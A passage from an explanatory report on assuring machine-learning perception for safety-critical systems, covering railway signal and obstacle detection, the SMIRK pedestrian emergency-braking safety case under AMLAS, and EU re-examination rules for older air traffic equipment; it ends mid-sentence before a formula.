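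The second is certified control. With each detection, the network must output a "certificate" containing the image, the type of sign and a box showing where it is, which a conventional program checks. The signs contain two similar shapes, which are horizontal for "stop" and tilted or vertical for the two signs that permit movement. The program looks inside the box for two separate outlines of similar size and angle, and accepts the sign if their angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one. Engineers can test and potentially verify this program in the usual way, without understanding the network.

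Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations with each combination of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Runs without a safety-critical situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, with checker for permission signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 |

Without safeguards, the train avoided every dangerous situation because it hardly moved. The network kept reporting nonexistent stop signals, and the train stopped at the first one. The checker removed all the false detections, which allowed the train to proceed, but it got into a dangerous situation in more than a third of the runs.

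Adding the checker to the shield made the system less safe. In some runs, the network correctly detected a permission signal, which then changed to "stop". The checker wrongly rejected the network's detection of the change, and the shield no longer intervened because a signal had already been detected at that position, so the train ran past the stop signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from checking, safety returned to almost the level of the shield alone, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

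These percentages do not estimate the risk in a real yard. At each step there was a 25% probability that something in the yard, such as a signal, would change, and the experiment used still images matched to the model's state instead of simulating a continuous journey. The experiment is more useful for finding design faults, and it found one that separate tests of the network and the checker could easily have missed.

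Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, evaluated the checker on its own. They pasted 74,935 signs, many blurred, darkened or distorted, onto images from real train journeys and ran networks of three sizes on the resulting images.

| Network | Wrong detections before checking | Wrong detections accepted | Correct detections before checking | Correct detections accepted |
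|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker eliminated almost every wrong detection, but it also rejected 9 to 19% of the correct ones. With the nano network, the share of all signs that the system correctly identified fell from 54% to 44%. The published recall figures show a smaller drop because they leave out the correct detections that the checker rejected. Roßbach and Leuschel note that a tighter limit on the angle would have excluded one of the wrong detections that the checker accepted, but it would probably also reject more genuine signs.

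Either safeguard would be hard to extend from signals to people. The checker works because a sign has a fixed shape that engineers can describe, and the shield works because a map can include every signal. A person has no fixed shape and is not on the map. A checker also examines only what the network reports, so it cannot detect a person the network has missed. Roßbach and Leuschel mention a different type of certificate, showing that there are no objects on the track for 100 metres. This avoids having to define a person, but engineers would have to find sensors and a checking program that could reliably establish this.

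### The driver as the benchmark

A developer who chooses comparison instead needs to know how well drivers perform. The regulation requires a reference system to have a proven and acceptable safety record, similar functions and interfaces, and similar operating conditions. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye. For a sensor that works differently, the developer must find another reference or use one of the other two methods, and still achieve at least the same level of safety. A laser scanner that detects obstacles in the dark better than a driver could therefore be harder to justify than a camera.

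Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The trains travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The dataset records each driver's reaction time and distance from the cube.

The paper does not report how many cubes the drivers missed, which a developer would need to know to calculate a failure rate. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, whereas a real driver may go for months without seeing an obstacle. A 90-centimetre cube 800 metres away spans about 3.9 arcminutes of a person's view in reality, but it spanned 3.8 in one simulator and 6.7 in the other, where it would have been easier to see.

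Field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji give a median daytime detection distance of 240 metres for a person and 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket. At night, both fall below 60 metres. Even with an instant reaction and the braking rate assumed earlier, a driver who sees a person at 240 metres can stop in time only if the train is travelling below about 79 km/h. At 60 metres, the limit is about 39 km/h. Accident data from one European region are consistent with these limits. Drivers there could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and only 12% in all conditions.

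A detector could therefore match the driver and still leave the train unable to avoid most collisions. This may be acceptable, since society already accepts trains with drivers. EUROCONTROL used similar reasoning for COAST when it aimed to be "as safe as before". But matching a driver does not give the detector an integrity level. In *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) quote a rate of one in 43,000 for UK passenger drivers passing signals at danger. If this means one in 43,000 red signals, a driver who approached one red signal an hour would pass one at danger about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That is worse than the loosest limit for SIL 1, and more than 200 times the SIL 3 limit that Gleirscher and colleagues use for obstacles. Responding to signals and detecting obstacles are different tasks, but the gap suggests that a detector could equal a good driver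 and still fall far short of SIL 3.

A comparison of results also cannot show whether development was as rigorous as an integrity level requires. Equal totals would not mean that everyone is equally safe, so developers would have to compare performance for separate groups and conditions. There is not yet enough data on drivers to do this.

Drivers also judge whether an object poses a risk and requires a response, and *Beyond object identification* (2024) argues that an automated system would have to do the same. A track worker who has stepped aside and a child running towards the rails may be equally far from the train. A system that stopped the train for both would cause many unnecessary delays, while one that ignored people beside the track could react too late to the child.

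### What railway staff said

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current and former UK railway professionals, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. All of them saw a fundamental difference between driving a train and driving a car. Two explained that a car driver can react to signals as they come into view, but a train driver has to know about signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or sometimes months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A detector that only looks ahead would lack this knowledge unless developers supplied it in another form, as KI-LOK did with its map of signals.

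The participants in Hunter and colleagues' study did not think the railway was ready to remove drivers. They were more positive about technology that would help drivers, particularly with reading signs and signals. They were recruited through the train drivers' union ASLEF, so they may have been more doubtful about driverless trains than railway staff in general, but their reasons are still worth considering. Several said that safety depends on signallers, maintenance and route design as well as on the driver. Better cameras would not fix problems such as a badly built drain beside the line.

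One union safety officer thought that the industry ought to discuss the risk that, if the railway closes, some passengers will travel by car, which is more dangerous. A detector whose false alarms often stopped trains could do harm in the same way, but its safety record would look excellent because no passenger would be hurt on the railway.

### Trials and approvals in late 2026

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that the railway industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. They name no learned detector with a safety approval, and neither safe.trAIn nor KI-LOK produced one. Roßbach and Leuschel describe full certification of the KI-LOK approach as "currently out of reach".

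In the AutomatedTrain project, the German rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO is working with industry and researchers to test driverless operation on real trains, focusing on shunting and on moving trains into and out of storage. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* describes the sensors that the partners are fitting to a Siemens Mireo regional train and an Alstom train from the Stuttgart S-Bahn. The conversions were due to begin in spring 2025. Digitale Schiene Deutschland planned to demonstrate driverless movements at the Siemens test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath and to collect sensor data on routes around Stuttgart.

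Shunting is a sensible place to start because trains move slowly. At 25 km/h and the same braking rate as before, a train can stop in about 24 metres, well within the distance at which a person is clearly visible on camera by day. Digitale Schiene Deutschland expects manufacturers to begin developing products for sale once the project is complete. Those manufacturers will still need an accepted way to show that the detector is safe, and they could not infer its performance at 160 km/h from a good record in a yard.

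## A published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

Manufacturers rarely publish the safety arguments for the detectors in their cars, but the makers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, released its code, data and whole safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies built it in a two-year project. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Their figures show that the detector fails one of the requirements they set, as written, and probably a second for one type of pedestrian, although they conclude that it meets them all.

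SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a runtime monitor compares that part of the image with the training data, and written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

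SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In each stage, the developer produces evidence and fits it into an argument pattern, a template of linked claims. The safety case contains all 34 items AMLAS prescribes, from requirements to test logs.

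### AMLAS and the road-vehicle standards

AMLAS covers a single learned component, so a car maker would use it alongside standards for the vehicle.

| Document | Subject | What it adds for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a car's electronics and software | Hazard ratings and integrity levels |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a function that works as designed | A search for situations the function handles badly |
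| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Treatment of AI errors that come from faults or from the limits of the model and its data |
| UL 4600 | Fully automated vehicles | A safety case for a vehicle with no driver to fall back on |
| AMLAS | One learned component, in any industry | A list of evidence for each stage, and patterns for arguing from it |

ISO 21448 is the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers who follow it search for unknown hazardous situations and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one they have not found. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues point out that each company still has to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. AMLAS helps with this. The SMIRK team wrote its first requirements using ISO 21448, then followed both processes together and found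 them compatible.

ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, too late for the SMIRK safety case to use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600 as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles, but SMIRK only assists a driver.

### Stages 1 and 2: from hazards to requirements

In the scoping stage, developers work out which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to satisfy. SMIRK has one such requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. Either failure could be fatal, but the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian and has almost no chance to counteract ghost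 braking.

The team deliberately chose an easy operational design domain (ODD). The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK's system requirement does not specify how often a missed pedestrian or ghost braking would be tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call acceptable risk targets a "fundamental input" to AMLAS and expect them to come from the safety assessment of the whole system. Without such a target, the team had no basis for calculating the detector's requirements.

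Stage 2 nevertheless calls for measurable requirements, covering both ordinary performance and robustness to variation. SMIRK's main performance requirements are:

- correct detection in at least 93% of cases within 80 metres;
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres;
- false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres;
- no more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences within 80 metres.

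The detector must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second. For robustness, it must recognise people of any size and appearance, in any upright pose.

A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which explains the distance limit. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance about people at a crossing, but Hawkins and colleagues say their examples are only for clarification. The SMIRK team checked the figure in a feasibility study and later in system tests. These checks can show that a detector is able to reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough.

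### From a tolerable risk to a miss rate

Most of SMIRK's requirements come from an earlier pedestrian study, which Pai criticises for explaining too little about how its numbers follow from safety objectives. He shows how a developer could derive such numbers, using the example of a camera that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system in his example can both warn the crew and brake the aircraft, but he analyses only the warning.

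A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots should see the sign themselves, and aviation guidance allows one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives the detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Assuming two signs in an average four-hour flight halves this to the target of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

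The number of images depends on how far the aircraft travels before it can stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. During a pilot's three-second reaction the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. The remaining 19 metres take about 1.2 seconds, enough for the twelve images in Pai's calculation if the camera supplies ten a second. Requiring six detections among the twelve leads to the limit he chose, a 10% miss rate per image.

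Pai also calculates how much test data the developer needs. The target would just be met at a miss rate of 12.4%, so he allows the measurement to be wrong by half the difference between that and 10%, or 0.012. To keep the probability of a larger error below one in a thousand, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400 independent images.

A developer could derive a requirement for SMIRK in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept SMIRK missing one pedestrian in 10,000, and that it needs to detect each pedestrian in only one of ten images. If misses are independent, the miss rate per image, p, must satisfy p¹⁰ ≤ 0.0001, so the network could miss the pedestrian in about 40% of images. If detection succeeds or fails in all ten images together, the network could miss the pedestrian in only 0.01% of images. SMIRK's limit of 7% is much stricter than necessary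 in the first case and 700 times too lax in the second.

### When misses come together

If a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it misses the same person in ten consecutive images with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, the probability is 10%. At ten images a second, ten misses delay braking by one second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres.

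Real detectors are likely to fall between these extremes, but even a small group of pedestrians whom the network always misses can greatly raise the probability of repeated misses. Suppose that the network never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because their clothes match the background, and misses everyone else in one image out of eleven. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is about 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent misses.

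Many systems pass detections to a tracker, which keeps track of an object for a while after the detector loses it. This covers only short gaps. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much greater effect.

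In an example in the AMLAS guidance, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this in every image, so the system takes a majority vote over several images. If the detector were wrong in 20% of images, a vote over five would be wrong about 6% of the time if the errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they were fully correlated. Hawkins and colleagues do not mention independence in the example.

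*The missing link* (2021) offers a safety case template that makes the assumption explicit. The developer first describes the sequence of errors that would be dangerous, then writes a "linking expression", a formula that uses the probabilities of errors in single images to calculate an upper limit on the probability of that sequence. The formula can vary with conditions, since rain or snow may disturb many successive images. An assessor can then challenge the formula directly. SMIRK's requirement about five consecutive images addresses the same problem more simply, by limiting how often misses cluster.

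### Stages 3 and 4: data and training

In Stage 3, developers specify what would make the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They then prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The SMIRK team wrote 20 data requirements. One is that the data include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and another limits how much larger a labelled box may be than the person.

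The team generated the data by sending eight simulated people through 616 scenarios each, or 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenarios contained spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which SMIRK should not brake for. No person or shape appeared in more than one of the three datasets. This separation is much stronger than in the Zurich study, where moments from the same aircraft encounter probably ended up in two sets.

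The separation left only three people for training: a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The team had checked the balance of ages and sexes across all three datasets together against Swedish accident statistics. Children made up 12.5% of the combined data, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths, but the development data contained no children.

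The team took its list of people who might appear on the road from the simulator's object catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. The data can therefore meet the team's definition of completeness and still omit wheelchair users, whom a careless definition of "pedestrian" leaves out.

In Stage 4, developers train the model, record the reasons for their choices and test the result on the internal test data. SMIRK uses a small version of the widely used object detector YOLOv5, with about 7.5 million parameters. The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the team set the threshold at 0.448 so that false detections occurred in 0.1% of validation images. On the internal test data, the false-detection rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, about four times the limit. Most of these errors involved cones and spheres, whereas the only shape in the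 development data was a cylinder.

Under AMLAS, developers go back to the data or the requirements if a model fails at this point. The SMIRK team instead relied on the monitor, which it had planned from the start.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned only from the training images, it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the copy exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. The first version compared whole images, which helped it detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed the total difference too little. The team then gave the monitor only the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. The monitor remained unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it within 10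 metres.

With the monitor, false detections in the internal test fell to 0.012%, and SMIRK met all the requirements.

### Stage 5: a requirement that changed during testing

AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development. Engineers from a company that had not trained the model tested SMIRK on 208,884 images of people and shapes that were not in its training data. The people were a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker.

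| Requirement | Limit as written | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK with its monitor meets all the requirements. For the last requirement, however, they compare the result with a limit of 3%, although the requirement allows only 1%, and they do not explain the change. On the verification data, SMIRK therefore fails the written requirement on sequences when it runs with the monitor, and it fails the requirement on false detections when it runs without the monitor.

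The 94.4% figure is too low because the total includes images with nobody in them. SMIRK found 98% of pedestrians when only images containing them are counted. The rate of false detections looks low because almost every image contains a pedestrian. Without the monitor, the detector made 330 false detections within 80 metres. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children it had found but outlined badly, for whom braking would have been right. Only 5,880 images had no pedestrian, so the detector mistook a pyramid for a person in almost 3% of them. The false-detection rate per image could be much higher on a road where most objects are not people.

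The detector's misses also clustered. Without the monitor, it missed a pedestrian in 0.14% of the relevant images. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high, even though the simulated world was very uniform.

The monitor's design makes the clustering of errors worse. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it regardless of what later images show, so one mistaken rejection of a pedestrian can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

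### The construction worker

The monitor removed every false detection of a shape, but it raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues report that, across all distances, misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600. Misses of women rose from 74 to 87, and misses of children from 4,126 to 4,329, mostly at distances beyond 80 metres.

The construction worker was the only man in the verification data, so he accounts for 92% of the extra misses. The network detected him well, but the monitor probably rejected him because he did not look like the three people in the training data, although Borg and colleagues do not discuss his case. Every simulated person went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close-range images. If so, SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit and conflicts with the requirement to recognise people whatever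 their appearance. The team did calculate a separate rate for children, whom it considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK missed them in only 0.8% of close-range images.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs a safe response to trigger, and SMIRK has no obvious one. The freight train with six detection channels stops when any channel is in doubt. SMIRK instead leaves the decision to the driver, because sudden braking can itself kill. This is reasonable given the hazard ratings, but it gives less protection to people who look unlike those in the training data.

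### Stage 6: braking in the simulator

In the last stage of AMLAS, developers test the component within the complete system in realistic scenarios and show that the system can tolerate the errors they expect. They must also argue that it will remain safe in operation. For a real car, that argument would include evidence from accidents and recalls.

The SMIRK team varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, and the car's speed. This gave 2,430 combinations, and the team used a program to choose 25 that together covered every pair of values. They chose 13 scenarios with shapes in the same way, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape.

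In two of the 25 original pedestrian tests, the car still hit the person. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is only to begin braking. In one, a pedestrian 15 metres away was too close for the car to stop, but braking reduced its speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. If the car had braked as hard as in the first collision, it would have slowed to about 11 metres per second. Borg and colleagues say only that it barely slowed. The radar may have reported the pedestrian late, but the test would not reveal this because it measures delay from the radar's report.

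The 50 pedestrian tests that SMIRK passed were selected simulated scenarios, so they do not establish a limit on how often it would fail to brake on a road. Even 50 successes in a random sample of real encounters would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than 5.8% of such encounters.

Hawkins and colleagues want developers to test the actual system wherever possible and, where they use a simulator, to show that it represents the real environment. They note that sensor noise and changes in friction are very difficult to simulate. SMIRK is only meant to operate in the simulator in which the team tests it, so the team automatically meets the requirement for a representative simulator, but the result is little evidence of how SMIRK would perform in a real car.

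The simulator made the task easier in several ways. Scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network saw very few of the bins, signs and animals that it might mistake for a person. The background barely changes apart from moving clouds. The car stood still while the team recorded the training images. Every pedestrian reflects radar in the same way, and every shape reflects it like a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that more realistic radar reflections might have changed the results. They also cite their earlier finding that similar tests in two simulators can produce considerably different results.

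Others have since reused the data for harder conditions. *PCICF* (2025) judged the original data insufficiently representative of city junctions because it shows only one pedestrian at a time, and extended it to groups of up to three. City junctions lie outside SMIRK's ODD, so this does not contradict the original safety case, but it does show that little of the evidence would carry over to a city street.

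### A complete argument with weak evidence

SMIRK's safety case has every part that AMLAS requires, but its accuracy target is borrowed, one of its limits became looser during testing, and its monitor often prevents braking for one group of pedestrians. These weaknesses illustrate the main criticism of methods built on argument patterns, which is that a developer can fill in every part of the pattern without showing that the evidence is strong enough. SMIRK's final argument for each stage is a short statement listing the supporting documents. Borg and colleagues themselves cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question how to decide whether a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently.

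*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development rather than operation, and for leaving developers with few tools to manage the evidence. Such a tool might have flagged the difference between the 1% and 3% limits.

The AMLAS guidance contains a partial answer. It tells developers not to use the method in isolation and to state the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties in each argument. Its patterns include "assurance claim points", where developers must give further reasons for trusting the data or the training process. Hawkins and colleagues also say that verification data should try to make the model fail, whereas the SMIRK team ran the same 616 scenarios with different people. Several of SMIRK's weaknesses therefore come from not applying the method fully. But the guidance doesn't explain how to calculate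 a target such as 93%, or how to judge whether a justification is good enough.

Later work fills some of these gaps. Pai's derivation connects the target to a tolerable risk, and a linking expression connects single images to dangerous sequences. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several newer methods, including an extension called AMLAS-r, and notes that such methods often add reliability to what they cover. Each still depends on someone checking whether the numbers support the claims. The SMIRK project held two formal inspections, which covered the requirements and the data specification but not the test results. The team relied on the peer review of its paper to check the safety case as a whole. The 3% limit is still in the published results, although a reviewer could have found the discrepancy by comparing them with the requirements. Experiments on reviewing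 safety cases give some idea of how often reviewers catch such errors.

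## Air traffic equipment approved under earlier rules

SMIRK's makers could plan their evidence while building the detector, but nobody can do that for equipment already in service when the rules change. In 2023 the EU replaced its approval rules for ground-based air traffic equipment. Older equipment kept its approval, and EASA has until October 2028 to check the more critical items. This new assessment of already approved equipment is called a re-examination.

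There is no known public re-examination of a learned component in air traffic equipment approved under earlier rules. Several methods exist, but each has a weakness that matters more for a trained model than for hand-written software.

### Three forms of approval

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) divides equipment by how critical it is.

| Form of approval | Equipment | Who issues it |
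|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Communication between controllers and pilots; tools for separating aircraft or preventing collisions | EASA |
| Declaration of design compliance | Ground-to-ground communication, navigation and surveillance | A manufacturer approved by EASA |
| Statement of compliance | Other equipment, such as that for weather, aeronautical information and traffic flow | The air traffic service provider, or an approved manufacturer at its request |

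A conflict-warning tool like the one for Zurich would probably need a certificate, because controllers would use it to separate aircraft. A climb-rate predictor used only to balance traffic against capacity would probably need just a statement of compliance. None of the three approvals expires, but EASA can revoke a certificate, and a declaration can become invalid if the equipment proves unacceptably risky in service.

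### What happens to older equipment

Under the previous law, Regulation 552/2004, manufacturers and service providers declared that their equipment met the requirements, and national authorities oversaw the declarations. Under Article 7 of the new regulation, equipment that held these declarations and was in operation before 5 October 2023 counts as having the corresponding new approval, without a new application. The European Commission included this rule to give manufacturers, EASA and national authorities time to adapt.

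Article 7(2) requires EASA to evaluate, by 5 October 2028, all older equipment that would now need a certificate or a declaration, and to publish the results. EASA must determine whether the equipment is as safe, secure, effective and interoperable as the current rules require. Any changes it considers necessary can wait until after that date, unless the problem could harm safety, in which case they apply immediately. EASA has no such duty for older equipment that would now need only a statement of compliance.

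Equipment that enters service between 5 October 2023 and 12 September 2028 can use a statement of compliance even if it would normally need a certificate or a declaration. From 13 September 2028 it will count as certified or declared, and EASA must evaluate it by 12 September 2030. Equipment that enters service after 12 September 2028 will need an actual certificate or declaration.

Article 7(2) leaves a gap because the older equipment counts as complying with the regulation after five years, even if EASA has not finished its evaluation.

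The evaluation could also be mostly a review of documents. According to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024), national authorities should supply, on request, the names of the provider and manufacturer, a brief description of the equipment, references to the specifications and the technical file, and any operating restrictions. They may also send the technical file itself. The list does not include training data, a record of failures in service, or a statement of whether the equipment contains a learned component.

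EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation*, an overview of the new approvals, covers the transition period but does not mention the evaluation. It is also unclear whether any of the older equipment contains a learned component.

If some of this equipment contains a machine-learning component, EASA has no binding standard for judging that component. EASA issued its first detailed specifications for ground equipment in October 2023, five months before Issue 02 of its non-binding machine-learning guidance. EASA can add special conditions to the certification requirements for equipment with unusual design features. But it normally does this when a manufacturer applies for a certificate, and nobody applied for the certificates that Article 7 grants automatically.

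### Is retraining a major change?

Older equipment can need reassessment sooner if it undergoes a major change, and EASA confirms that the statement of compliance must be reissued. EASA counts a change as major if it involves a new concept of operation, new technology, new or modified software functions, different hardware or a modified architecture. A change is also major if it affects how the provider shows compliance, or alters the equipment's limitations or deviations from the specifications. For any other change, the provider only has to record it, justify calling it minor, update the documents and confirm that the equipment still complies.

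Retraining does not fit clearly into either category. A retrained conflict predictor has the same function, hardware and architecture as before, so a provider could reasonably call the change minor. But every weight may be different, and so may the prediction for any pair of aircraft, so an assessor could argue that the software's function has changed. The provider, or an approved manufacturer acting for it, makes the initial classification.

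The rules may also discourage useful updates. According to EASA, equipment that a provider installs during the transition period can stay in operation even if its manufacturer still lacks EASA's approval in September 2028, but it will need a certificate or a declaration if the provider wants to modify it. A provider whose model has become less accurate as traffic changed could therefore keep using it without new approval, but retraining it could require the full approval process.

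### Gap analysis, and a model that had to be rebuilt

In a gap analysis, an assessor compares an existing component with the guidance that a new one would have to follow. The assessor lists the relevant objectives, such as those in Issue 02 for the component's assurance level and AI level, and looks for evidence that the component meets each one. If evidence is missing, the assessor then finds out whether anyone can still produce it.

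Some evidence is easy to produce after development. For example, engineers can test whether a model's output stays stable under sensor noise if they have the model and suitable data. But the assessor needs records from development to confirm that the developers kept the test set separate while choosing between models. If those records no longer exist, the provider may have to restrict the component's use, add a runtime monitor or replace it.

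Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, had to replace their model, which recognises facial expressions for an art installation where a film changes with the viewer's apparent emotions. The system is not safety-critical, since a mistake only changes the film. They assessed it themselves, and only for reliability and fairness, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that also covers autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection.

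In an earlier assessment, the original model failed to meet several requirements. Its developers no longer maintained the software, so the researchers could record the problems but not fix them. They then rebuilt the model from its published description and performance figures, and based an improved version on this copy. They acknowledge that the copy may not behave exactly like the original.

The copy was 54% accurate at choosing between four emotions, but its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% that would mean it had no preference. Autischer and colleagues also report an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or 1.386. A runtime monitor that relied on these scores would have had almost no way to tell good answers from bad ones, a problem that the accuracy figure alone did not reveal.

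The datasets also had no record of the age, sex or race of the people in the images, so the researchers could not check whether the model worked equally well for different groups. They used another program to estimate these characteristics, added a third set of images and trained a much larger network.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
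| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved model meets the catalogue's requirements in the two areas they examined. They count the model's higher confidence as an improvement, but its confidence is now about ten percentage points above its accuracy, which suggests that it is overconfident. The new labels also showed that accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.6% for older people. The researchers did not correct this because they found no suitable data and older people were not the installation's main audience. If people over 70 made up more than about a third of the audience, overall accuracy would fall below the study's minimum of 60%.

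The finding about missing records is relevant to air traffic equipment because it does not depend on the model's purpose. An assessor can run an old model on new data, but cannot work out from its weights which people, aircraft or weather conditions were in the training data. Estimating the missing information with another program adds that program's errors. Rebuilding the model avoids the problem but produces a new component. The study shows how to replace a poorly documented model in this way, but gives no method for justifying continued use of the original.

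### A clean record and a change in traffic

An operator might argue that missing records matter little if the equipment has worked well for years. This service-history argument requires the operator to define a failure, count the hours or encounters, and confirm that the component stayed the same throughout. The operator must also show that somebody would have noticed a failure. The formula for failure-free testing then gives the failure rate that the record supports, as long as future traffic resembles past traffic.

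Suppose a conflict-warning tool has handled one million encounters without missing a conflict. With 95% confidence, its miss rate is below about three in a million. If only 1,000 of those encounters involved a particular rare aircraft type, then with the same confidence, the miss rate for that type is only known to be below about three in a thousand.

If an airline then buys many aircraft of this type, the record supports a much weaker claim about the tool as a whole.

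| Rare type's share of encounters | Overall miss rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 30 in a million |
| 10% | 300 in a million |

The tool has not changed, and it may handle the rare type well. But with that type at 10% of traffic, the supported limit is a hundred times higher than it was. To restore the original claim, the operator would need about 100,000 encounters with the type without a failure, and has only 1,000. More years of the old traffic would barely help, because it included so few of these encounters.

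The record may also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, warn that a model can get worse as its data change while the usual measures of computer performance stay normal. An air traffic controller may see and resolve a conflict before anyone realises that the tool missed it. The operator would have to replay recorded traffic through the tool to find such cases.

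### Reconstructing the operating conditions

An assessor needs to know which conditions the component was meant for to find out whether traffic has changed. Older equipment may have no written ODD for its learned component. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reconstruct one from recordings.

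Engineers first collect records of operating conditions, such as the speeds and positions of aircraft, and mark any that are known to lie outside the ODD. They set some of the remaining records aside for calibration and remove near-duplicates from the rest. Each record that is left then gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance from the record grows. The method combines these scores into an overall score for any condition x:

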